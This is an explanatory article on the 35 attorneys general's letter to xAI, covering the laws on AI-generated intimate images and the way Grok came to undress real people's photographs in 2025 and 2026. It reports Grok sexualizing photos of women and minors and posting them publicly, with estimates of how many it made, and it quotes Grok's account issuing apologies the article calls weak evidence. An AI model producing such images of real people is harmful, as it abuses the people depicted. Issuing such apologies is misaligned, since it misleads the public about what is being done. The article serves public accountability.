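# The January 2026 letter from 35 attorneys general to xAI about Grok's sexual images

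## Background: Grok, intimate-image abuse and the powers of state attorneys general

On 23 January 2026, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. For weeks, people had been using Grok to alter photographs of others, including children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual situations. The attorneys general demanded that xAI stop Grok from making such pictures and remove those already in circulation. Their power to force the company to comply depended on a mix of state and federal laws, some of which had not been tested on AI-generated images and some of which were not yet in force.

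### The company, the network and the chatbot

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers, and the company released Grok that November. Musk had bought the social network Twitter, now X, in October 2022. In March 2025 xAI acquired X in an all-stock deal, so by the time of the letter one company controlled both Grok's image generator and the network where many of its images appeared.

People can use Grok through its own app and website or on X, where in January 2026 a user could prompt it in a reply to somebody else's post. Its tool for making and editing pictures and video, Grok Imagine, had a "spicy mode" setting for sexually explicit content. Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) reported that, unlike other chatbots, Grok in many cases also shared the pictures publicly on its own X feed. A picture made in a private chat reaches other people only if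 the user shares it.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, ten days after the letter, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. In July xAI became SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the change to President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Documents from different months of 2026 therefore use different names for the same company.

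### What counts as an intimate image

Nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) are nude, sexual or undressed pictures of a real person that somebody made or shared without that person's consent. The older term, "revenge porn", described what was then the typical case, a former partner sharing a real photograph, but NCII also includes AI-generated pictures. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of minors; federal statutes still use the term "child pornography". A nudify tool is software that alters an ordinary photograph to make the person in it appear undressed. *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, notes that online undressing services had operated for years before Grok, often with minimal safeguards.

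Statutory definitions are narrower than these everyday meanings, which matters because so many of the Grok pictures showed women and girls in bikinis or other skimpy clothing rather than naked. For adults, the federal definition of an "intimate visual depiction" comes from a 2022 law, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. It covers the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple of an identifiable person, and certain depictions of bodily fluids or sexually explicit conduct. A Grok picture of a woman in an opaque bikini shows none of the listed body parts. Transparent clothing is less clear because the statute doesn't define "uncovered." If a nipple is plainly visible through the fabric, a prosecutor can argue that it is uncovered, and a defendant can answer that cloth is a covering.

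Lawyers disagreed about the bikini pictures from the start. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire* that a picture of a nude person may meet the definition while "someone in a bikini may not be". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Salon (2026) that many of the skimpy bikini photos could be illegal, and urged people to ask for their removal. For an ordinary swimsuit picture of an adult, the text better supports Jain's view. A clothed picture might still qualify as "sexually explicit conduct", which the definition also covers. That phrase is borrowed from the child pornography statutes, where it includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the pubic area, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a particular pose amounts to that.

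Different rules apply to images of children. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* on child exploitation defines child pornography to include a computer-generated image that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. It also includes a picture altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in such conduct. The child need not be nude. In a 1994 note printed beside the criminal provisions, Congress declared that "exhibition" is not limited to nude exhibitions, or even to those where outlines show through clothing. Courts assess non-nude pictures with the Dost test, a set of factors from a 1986 case that includes the focus of the picture, the child's pose and whether the image seems meant to arouse. An innocent beach photograph of a child in a swimsuit is not child pornography under this test, but an AI-generated image of a child posed sexually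 in the same swimsuit may be, and distributing it can bring years in prison. A defendant can sometimes avoid conviction by showing that no actual minor was involved in making an image, but this defense is unavailable if the picture is an altered image of an identifiable child.

### State laws and the Take It Down Act

States passed laws against distributing intimate images without consent well before Congress made it a federal crime. They adopted a range of such laws over about 12 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Some, including New York's, expressly cover digitally created or altered images. Others were written with photographs in mind, so whether they cover fakes is open to dispute. By May 2025, the highest courts of six states had upheld such laws against free-speech challenges. Dozens of states also had statutes against CSAM, and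 CyberScoop reported that many of these specifically targeted AI-generated material.

The 2022 federal law lets a victim sue whoever disclosed the image for either actual damages or a fixed $150,000, and seek a court order to stop the disclosure. The law does not mention digitally altered images, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether they are covered.

Congress addressed AI images directly in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act has two parts that take effect on different dates.

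The criminal provisions took effect immediately. It is now a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery". If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or was intended to, that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the person is a minor, prosecutors must instead show that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or abuse the child or to arouse someone, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. These provisions exclude CSAM because harsher laws already cover it.

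Two limits matter for Grok. The crime is publishing, so a person who generates a picture and keeps it to themselves does not commit it. And a "digital forgery" is defined as an *intimate* visual depiction that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. A bikini picture that does not qualify as an intimate image is therefore not a forgery either, although CyberScoop suggested that victims shown in bikinis or lingerie might find relief under the forgery provisions.

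The statute applies to "any person", a term that federal communications law extends to corporations, so its wording does not support CyberScoop's further claim that prosecutors could charge only the users who prompted Grok, not xAI or Musk. Waldman, an expert Axios interviewed, thought all the parties involved could face liability. xAI's liability would be hard to prove, though, because the government would have to show that the company knowingly published a given picture. That typically requires actual awareness of what the material was, and a chatbot that posts automatically leaves little evidence of anyone's awareness.

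The removal part of the law gave platforms a year to prepare, until 19 May 2026. From that date a "covered platform", usually a public website or app that primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, must let people report intimate images of themselves that someone published without their consent. A valid request is written and signed, identifies the picture and states that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the picture down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. X easily fits the definition of a covered platform, but Grok's separate app and website fit it less well because people mostly use them to make pictures rather than share them in a forum.

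Even the removal duty's application to AI images was open to some argument. The removal provisions refer only to "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal ones mention digital forgeries separately, so a court might conclude that Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty. The Congressional Research Service set out both that reading and the opposite one. The latter looks stronger, since the Act treats a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. Some groups objected that the removal rules are too broad, because platforms may take down lawful pictures and the person who posted them has no way to contest it.

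In January 2026, a woman who found a fake nude of herself on X could not yet invoke the 48-hour rule. State attorneys general would not be able to enforce it even later, because Congress gave that power to the FTC alone. Jain wondered how committed the Trump administration would be to enforcing the law against Musk. Amy Mushahwar, a privacy lawyer at the firm Lowenstein Sandler, expected the states to move aggressively even if the federal government did not.

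### Section 230 and pictures that a machine makes

Any state that took legal action against X would have to contend with Section 230 of the Communications Act, a provision added in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. Section 230 makes an exception for federal criminal law but not for state law, so it can defeat a state attorney general's suit as well as a private one.

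The protection does not cover content that the service helped create. Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. The site had immunity for a blank text box where users could write what they wanted, even when they wrote something discriminatory, but not for the search system it had built to filter listings by sex and sexual orientation.

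It was uncertain which side of that line a chatbot's output fell on. Those who would extend immunity to it argue that a model acts only when a user prompts it and uses only material other people supplied, as a search engine does when it assembles snippets or completes a query. Their opponents reply that the program composes something new, which makes its owner at least partly responsible for creating it, and the statute does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part". Three months before the letter, an expert told Fortune (2025) that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, but conceded that no court had settled the matter. Four days before the letter, Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) still described the position as unclear. It quoted the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat the model and the user as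 co-creators, a status without clear precedent.

The case against Section 230 immunity is comparatively strong for Grok, because the user supplies a photograph and a request but Grok adds the nudity or sexual pose that does the harm. Although ITIF is wary of new AI rules and defends Section 230, it argued that a service should be responsible for the legality of images that its chatbot both generates and posts publicly. It distinguished this from a user who makes a picture with a tool and then decides to share it. By that reasoning, xAI would be more exposed to liability for Grok's public replies on X than for pictures that users made in the separate app. The argument for immunity is as much about fairness as about the statute's text. Miers, another of Reason's interviewees, found it hard to justify holding a company liable when it has installed reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately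 gets around them. Whether that argument protects xAI would depend on how good its safeguards were, which is a question of fact.

### What an attorney general can do

Voters elect the attorney general in most states. The office represents the state in court and enforces many of its civil laws against companies. Its criminal powers vary, and in many states local prosecutors bring most criminal cases. Attorneys general usually act against businesses under consumer protection law, the state statutes against unfair or deceptive practices. A company may be acting deceptively if its published rules forbid sexual images of real people while its product makes them on request. It may be acting unfairly if it causes serious harm that people cannot reasonably avoid, and a woman can do little to stop a stranger from giving her holiday photo to a chatbot. But some of these statutes cover only dealings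 with consumers, so a company could argue that they don't protect people who never used its product.

A public letter is the mildest step an attorney general can take, and it does not legally require the company to do anything. In *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, the law firm Kelley Drye described the January letter as a use of the "power of the pen and press" and noted that most of the signing states had announced no formal investigation. The firm said attorneys general use such letters even where they may lack a clear path to enforcement. A letter can still have legal consequences later, because a company that has received a detailed description of what its product does will struggle to claim it didn't know.

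A formal demand for documents is legally binding. Depending on the state, it is a subpoena or a "civil investigative demand", and an attorney general can generally issue one before filing suit. The company must hand over records and answer written questions, and sometimes its employees must testify under oath. In a case like Grok's, the records might include internal safety tests, logs of complaints or messages about when to switch on a filter. The company can ask a judge to narrow the demand. If it refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask a judge to enforce the demand, and a company that defies the judge is in contempt of court. The demand gives the state information but does not require the company to change its product.

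A cease-and-desist letter accuses a company of breaking particular laws with its product and tells it to stop, often by a set date. Lawyers see it as an escalation because a lawsuit usually follows. By itself, though, it has less force than a demand for documents because an attorney general's letter is not a court order. Ignoring it is risky because many state statutes set higher penalties for knowing or willful violations, and the letter is good evidence that the company knew about the alleged violations.

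The state has to sue to force a company to change its product. A judge can order the company to stop the unlawful conduct, sometimes provisionally while the case is pending, and can impose civil penalties and, in many states, order repayment to people who lost money. Legislatures usually set the penalty per violation, so the total for an image generator depends heavily on whether a violation is one picture, one victim or one day of operation. Many suits end in a settlement that a court enters as a binding order. Without a settlement, the state has to prove its case, which can take years, and overcome Section 230 if the company raises it.

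In the weeks before the letter, the federal government had also begun trying to limit state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the US Attorney General 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation. It also directed the Commerce Department to list onerous state laws within 90 days, and threatened those states with the loss of some federal broadband money. The order does not repeal any state law. Because it targets laws about AI, a general consumer protection statute is a less obvious candidate for challenge than one written for chatbots.

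The order exempts state child safety protections only in its section on future legislation, which bars the President's advisers from proposing that Congress override them. The instructions to the task force contain no such exemption. The legislative exemption does not mention intimate images of adults, although it allows for "other topics as shall be determined".

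## How Grok came to make sexual images, August 2024 to December 2025

Grok could not make images at its launch, and xAI added that ability in stages over the next two years. The fullest chronology is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's federal privacy law. It draws on written answers from xAI and from X Corp., the company that runs X, so most of the dates come from the companies themselves. The reasons for the changes are harder to establish, and most of the evidence about them comes from former employees, journalists and plaintiffs.

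### From written descriptions to other people's photographs

In August 2024 xAI added an image generator to the Grok tab on X. It used a model from another company, Black Forest Labs, to make pictures from written descriptions. A journalist at The Verge got it to produce named politicians, celebrities and scenes of terrorism, and the only request it rejected was for a naked woman. In December 2024 xAI replaced that model with its own, Aurora, and also offered it in the separate Grok app and website. Pictures in all of these places were private by default. Grok was not yet very useful as a nudify tool, because it worked from text and a private person's likeness has to come from a photograph.

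In March 2025, xAI began letting people request pictures from @Grok, the chatbot's account on X, which replies publicly when a user tags it in a thread. About a month later, it also let them request edits to pictures.

A user could edit a photograph in someone's post with a single message, by replying to the post, tagging @Grok and describing the change in ordinary words. xAI's filters were supposed to catch forbidden requests and forbidden results. If they blocked neither the request nor the result, the account posted the altered photograph as a reply in the same thread, where the person pictured, her friends and strangers could see it. The City of Baltimore alleges in its complaint against the companies, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), that Grok could produce up to four images from a text request in three to five seconds.

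Someone using a separate nudify tool typically has to find one, save the victim's photograph, upload it, perhaps pay, download the result and decide whether and where to post it. If they keep it private, the victim may never find out. On X, the photograph was already in the thread, the editor was free, and Grok published the result automatically. The edit reached the victim and her followers at once, before the user could reconsider or a moderator could step in. The request was public and carried the user's account name, but that evidently did not deter enough people.

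The companies told the Canadian commissioner that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people whose photographs were used, and argued that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner rejected that argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and ran it as a business.

### The reports of May and June 2025

The first reports came within weeks of the editing function's release. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed that people were using Grok to undress women who had posted photographs of themselves, and the news site 404 Media published the story on 6 May 2025. Newcombe reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok refused requests for full nudity but would put the woman in lingerie or a bikini, usually in the thread itself and occasionally behind a link to a separate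 chat. Dozens of users appeared to be doing it, and the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya. xAI's filter thus allowed images up to roughly the point where the federal definition of an intimate image begins.

When Phumzile Van Damme, a South African activist, challenged Grok on X, its account replied that there was "a gap in our safeguards" and that xAI would review its policies. Several outlets later treated such messages as company statements. The messages are weak evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or intended, because a language model will produce a plausible apology whether or not a review is under way. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment before publication.

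Digital Camera World reported later in May that Grok had begun to decline such requests, but the practice continued. Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checking organization, still described it as current and found one altered photograph that had drawn 121,700 views by 24 May. In June, users began requesting pictures that added what looked like semen to women's faces, including the face of a Glamour reporter who wrote about it. A screenshot of one such exchange had 25 million views by X's count, according to Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?*. xAI seems to have blocked the requests that had made the news without removing Grok's underlying ability to make such images.

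*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites a person who had worked with Grok's image generator. From the spring of 2025 onward, this person often came across requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. That is one anonymous worker's impression, not a measurement, but it also suggests that Grok's filter did not work. Two other people told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

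### Grok Imagine and spicy mode

In July 2025 xAI began replacing Aurora with Grok Imagine, both on X and in the app. The new model was better at preserving a face from the original photograph, which made altered pictures more convincing. Grok Imagine also made short videos. After generating a picture, a user could choose among four ways to animate it, including a new "spicy" mode. The video tool reached paying users in the app by 4 August and everyone three days later.

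Jess Weatherbed of The Verge tried spicy mode on 5 August and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's “Grok Imagine”* (2025) describes tests on 11 August in which the app offered the spicy option only for pictures Grok had generated, not for real photographs that users uploaded. The generated pictures could still closely resemble real people. Spicy mode therefore made explicit videos from synthetic pictures in a private app, whereas the @Grok editing that had caused the trouble in May made less explicit alterations to real photographs in public. Much of the later criticism did not distinguish between the two.

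The age check was minimal. On a phone, the box for the user's year of birth was already filled in with 2000, so a child who continued without changing it was treated as an adult. The website offered two buttons and highlighted the one for people aged 18 or over.

xAI had promoted Grok as permissive from the start. Its launch announcement in 2023 promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In the summer of 2025 an xAI employee, Mati Roy, wrote on X that Grok Imagine had "a spicy mode that can do nudity", in a post that has since disappeared. Business Insider (2025) described a product line built to provoke, with a flirtatious female avatar that could undress on command. The Post's reporters connect this to a push for users. According to former employees, Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot,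 and xAI relaxed its rules for the staff who label training material. It had once told them to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer, one of them said, labeling AI-generated nudes was fine.

xAI's written policy pointed the other way. The acceptable use policy in force from 2 January 2025 forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualization of children. Baltimore's complaint goes further and quotes what it calls the companies' own marketing, to the effect that spicy mode strictly prohibited deepfakes and did not accept photographs of real people. But the website it cites for this does not appear to belong to xAI. The acceptable use policy is much firmer ground for a claim that the company broke its public promises.

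### What xAI told the model about sex and age

A system prompt is text that a company puts before every conversation to steer its model. xAI publishes Grok's, which is unusual, and critics examined it closely in January 2026. *Safety Instructions*, by pre63, reproduces the Grok 4 version on a code-sharing site, in a copy last active on 9 December 2025. In the prompt, xAI tells the model to assume good intent, for example that the words "teenage" or "girl" do "not necessarily imply underage". xAI also tells it to treat users as adults, avoid moralizing and enforce no content policies beyond those in the prompt. There are "no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes".

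The same document lists child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions, first among the things Grok must not help with. The list does not include sexual images of real adults made without their consent. The permission for adult content covers fiction, so it doesn't extend to undressing a real woman in an image, but the document contains no instruction to refuse such requests.

The sentence about age is literally true, since eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds are teenagers and many people call grown women girls. But it is a poor rule for a system that makes sexual pictures, because it favors treating people of doubtful age as adults, and a mistake means sexualizing a child. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, argued that it could lead Grok to treat warnings about child abuse material as inapplicable, and that mentioning the words might even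 make the model focus on them. This is a reasonable guess about how language models behave, but Salvaggio reported no test of it. Salvaggio also describes the line as an instruction about generating images, but in pre63's copy it applies to all queries.

The published prompts also don't establish what Grok was running on a given day. Willison, a software developer who follows such prompts, noted in July 2025 that a passage xAI had blamed for antisemitic replies was missing from the history of its published prompts. Image requests also passed through separate filters that the system prompt does not describe. The prompts are good evidence of what xAI was willing to tolerate, but weaker evidence of why a particular picture got through. Virginia's November 2026 lawsuit makes its own allegations about the prompts.

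### The consumer groups' request of 14 August 2025

Ten days after spicy mode's release, the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups asked for an investigation. ConsumerAffairs reported that the groups sent their letter to the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, 93 US attorneys' offices and the Federal Trade Commission. The signatories included Common Sense Media, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

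Their central claim was that xAI was knowingly facilitating content that broke laws against AI-generated NCII, which by their count 38 states had passed, and that generating it might itself be an unfair or deceptive practice. They argued that spicy mode's output was easy to use for blackmail. They also wrote that using people's photographs to train the model without notice, consent or payment was unfair and deceptive, and that producing someone's likeness might violate that person's right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's image. They said the age check might breach the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act or state age-verification laws, and they called it a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users into a choice.

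Some of these theories were stronger than others. Any investigator could see the age check, and consumer protection law is well suited to manipulative design. The federal children's privacy act fit less well because it governs the collection of personal data from children under 13, not their exposure to pornography. The training claims rested on inference because xAI does not disclose its training data. The central claim was difficult to support while spicy mode refused uploaded photographs, since a prosecutor would have had to show that a synthetic figure depicted an identifiable person. The edits that @Grok had been making to real photographs in public since the spring would have been a stronger example, but the letter did not mention them.

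The groups warned that lifting the restriction on real photographs was "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment" and would lead to a great many deepfakes.

No office is known to have acted on the request before 2026, although early inquiries by attorneys general are often confidential. Later in August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to xAI and about a dozen other AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey joins coalition demanding companies end predatory AI interactions* shows that revelations about Meta's chatbots prompted that letter, not spicy mode. On 5 January 2026, as sexual images spread across X, the Consumer Federation of America asked the authorities again in its *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

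### The edit button of December 2025

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Clicking it took the user to Grok's website, which altered the picture. The user could then download the result or post it on X. This was closer to an ordinary nudify tool than tagging @Grok was, because the result stayed private until the user shared it, but with the button people didn't have to find a tool and move the photograph into it. The button also made the feature visible to anyone who looked at a picture on X, including the many users who had never thought of tagging a chatbot.

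Accounts differ on how much the button mattered. According to the Post, xAI merged its editing tools into X in December and let anyone with an account make AI pictures. Users had already been able to request edits from @Grok for about eight months, according to the companies' chronology. In its complaint, Baltimore calls the button a "key driver" of the images, but the Canadian commissioner found that the concerns arose mainly from @Grok's public replies. The button may have drawn people to image editing in general, and some of them then did it in public. The city also alleges that output "exploded" with the release of Grok 4.1 on 17 November, though the commissioner's chronology records no change to the image tools on that date.

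Neither company had studied the risk very carefully. X Corp. had assessed the privacy effects of Aurora but did not update that assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI left @Grok out of its assessment, reasoning that the account merely gave users another way to reach existing services and involved no new processing of data. The commissioner replied that posting the result where everyone in the thread can see it is a separate harm to privacy. xAI had considered that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, and rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes a "low" risk given its safeguards. For most of 2025, its AI safety team had two or three people, according to the Post's sources. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving.

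xAI and X Corp. told the commissioner that they became aware on 28 December that people were using Grok to make nonconsensual sexual images, and blamed "adversarial users" who had got around the safeguards. That may be true of the wave that was then building. As an account of when they learned what Grok could do to a stranger's photograph, it is hard to believe after the press reports of May, the posts that tens of millions of people saw in June and the warnings from X's own safety teams.

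## The surge of sexualized images and how it was counted, December 2025 to January 2026

In the nine days before 31 December 2025, Grok's account on X posted 311,762 images. In the next nine days, up to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) published these totals in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It is harder to say how many of the images were sexual, how many of the people in them had consented and how many of those people were children.

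### How the practice spread

Requests to undress people increased throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that studies online platforms. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to those posts. Musk probably accelerated the trend rather than started it, because requests were already increasing and the edit button had arrived a week earlier.

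Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself just before midnight that night, in a red dress and in bed with her cat. The next day she saw strangers asking Grok to put her in a bikini and assumed it would refuse. Pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating on X, and when she protested, other users requested more explicit ones. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reported this on 2 January. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to alter a picture of her and her boyfriend in a bar. One had removed the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had reduced the bikini to dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no answer, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*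 (2026).

Most of the targets seem to have been people like these, not celebrities. In *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the subject, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. A vision model recognized public figures in only 6 percent of them. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok for any purpose. About 95 percent were replies, nearly all of them under somebody else's post. Only three in ten of the users who requested images showed a face in their profile picture, and 83 percent of those appeared to be men.

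Users also targeted well-known women. They had Grok put Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, found sexualized pictures of herself and later sued. Some of the harassment was about religion or ethnicity as well as sex. Tenbarge's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women* described WIRED magazine's review of 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January. In about 5 percent, users had Grok remove women's religious or cultural clothing or add it. One account with more than 180,000 followers had Grok remove the headscarves of three Muslim women and put them in partly see-through dresses, and the result drew over 700,000 views. Many such pictures fall outside any legal definition of an intimate image, and some would not count as sexualized in the estimates below.

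The surge subsided after 9 January, when X restricted Grok's image replies to paying users. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracks deepfakes, counted more than 7,700 sexualized images an hour on 7 January and about 1,500 an hour after the restriction. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10 percent of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half at the turn of the year.

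### What xAI, X and Musk said

The chatbot made the earliest apparent admission. According to AI Forensics, Grok's account apologized on 28 December for sexualized images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. Within a week it also posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", a line quoted by many, including Fatimah (2026) in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Like the chatbot's similar message in May, these posts are poor evidence of what anyone at xAI was doing.

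Journalists who wrote to xAI, including Reuters when it asked about sexualized images of children, received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". Tenbarge describes the reply as automated, so we can infer little from it about what the company believed, except that xAI was content to let it stand as its answer. On 2 January, Musk responded to bikini edits of famous people with laughing emojis.

The next day, Musk wrote that people who made illegal pictures with Grok would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's Safety account used almost the same words, and added that X removes such material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. In this first substantive position, the companies put the responsibility on users and promised action only against illegal content. Many of the pictures showed adults in bikinis, which federal law may not cover, so X could leave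 most of them up without breaking its promise. When Maddie reported another post by one of the users who had altered her picture, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site's engagement over the previous four days had been its highest ever. Bier did not mention the pictures, and the figure does not show how much of the traffic they brought in. On 14 January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement covered only naked images, and most of the pictures of children that researchers had described by then showed them in swimwear or transparent clothing. Musk could have said this even if he knew about all of those.

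### Counts from a few minutes of posts

The first counts came from people watching Grok's posts as they appeared. Over ten minutes at midday US Eastern time on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 requests for Grok to edit a photograph so that the person appeared to be wearing a bikini. Most of the photographs were of young women. Grok fully complied with at least 21 requests, producing images of women in translucent or string-thin bikinis. It partly complied with seven more, for example by showing the person in underwear but going no further. Reuters could not establish the ages of most of the women.

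Unusually, this count started from requests, so it gives some idea of how often Grok refused. Grok fully or partly met at least 27 percent of the requests, far below the 90 percent that a former worker estimated to the Washington Post. The 27 percent is a minimum because most of the requests vanished from X within 90 minutes, and Reuters could not always tell whether Grok had answered before they did. The count also covered only ten minutes at one time of day, so it is weak evidence about a whole week, and Reuters said it could not determine the full scale.

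Other quick counts gave very different rates. The detection company Copyleaks estimated in December that Grok was making "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute", according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. On 6 January WIRED saw at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, a rate of more than a thousand an hour. Grok was posting thousands of images an hour, so someone watching its public feed could easily miss most of them. These figures show that the practice was constant, but they are too low to serve as totals.

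### Three estimates of the scale

Oh collected images from @Grok for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and classified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", or about 160,000 over the whole day. Oh also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. Indicator, a publication about online deception, mistakenly gave 6,700 as the total for the day.

Oh found that the five leading websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour over the same period. Grok's rate was about 85 times that, though the ratio is often quoted as 84. The Star's wording leaves it unclear whether 79 is the average for each site or the figure for all five together. It is probably the combined figure, because when Oh's later data showed Grok's rate had fallen to about 1,500 an hour, Tenbarge reported that this was 20 times the output of the top five sites combined, and 1,500 divided by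 79 is 19. Dedicated deepfake sites specialize in pornography, while much of Grok's output on X showed people in swimwear or underwear, so the ratio does not mean that Grok was making 84 times as much pornography. It is still good evidence of how many people were having pictures of others altered.

Conger and colleagues analyzed a much larger set, 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified the images that contained women, another judged whether those images were sexual, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. At least 41 percent of the full set were sexualized images of women. At that rate, about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images from the nine-day surge would be too, an estimate the reporters called conservative.

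The largest estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X; a court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, were sexualized, which scales up to 3,002,712. That total is an extrapolation, not an exact count, but the sample is large enough that sampling error alone would change it by only about 30,000 either way.

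The CCDH's definition of "sexualized" was broad enough to include an ordinary beach photograph. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition as covering photorealistic pictures of a person in sexual positions, angles or situations, pictures of a person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", and pictures with sexual fluids.

### Why the estimates differ

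Three million images in 11 days is an average of about 11,400 an hour, compared with Oh's estimate of 6,700.

| Estimate | Period | All Grok images per hour | Sexualized images per hour | Sexualized share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 17,500 | 11,400 | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues, women only | 31 December to 8 January | 20,400 | 8,300 | 41% |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | 7,900 | 6,700 | 85% |

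Oh's rate is lower than the CCDH's because the total number of images behind it is smaller. Oh's two figures imply that Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour of every kind, less than half the average in the Tweet Binder data. A stricter definition does not explain the gap, because Oh classified 85 percent of the images as sexualized, compared with the CCDH's 65 percent. At 65 percent, Oh's rate would have been about 5,100 an hour and the gap wider.

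Grok may have posted fewer images than usual on the day Oh chose. To explain the whole gap, it would have had to post only about 190,000 in those 24 hours, compared with an average of about 490,000 a day over the nine days. Oh's rate for 7 January was only slightly higher, so the lull would have had to last several days in the middle of the surge. It seems more likely that Oh's method missed some images. An analyst whose work WIRED reviewed collected links to Grok's images on 31 December and also got about 7,500 an hour, which may be close to the most that someone can gather from outside X. Deletions would have lowered such counts further. When WIRED opened more than a third of that analyst's 15,000 links, over 2,500 no longer worked.

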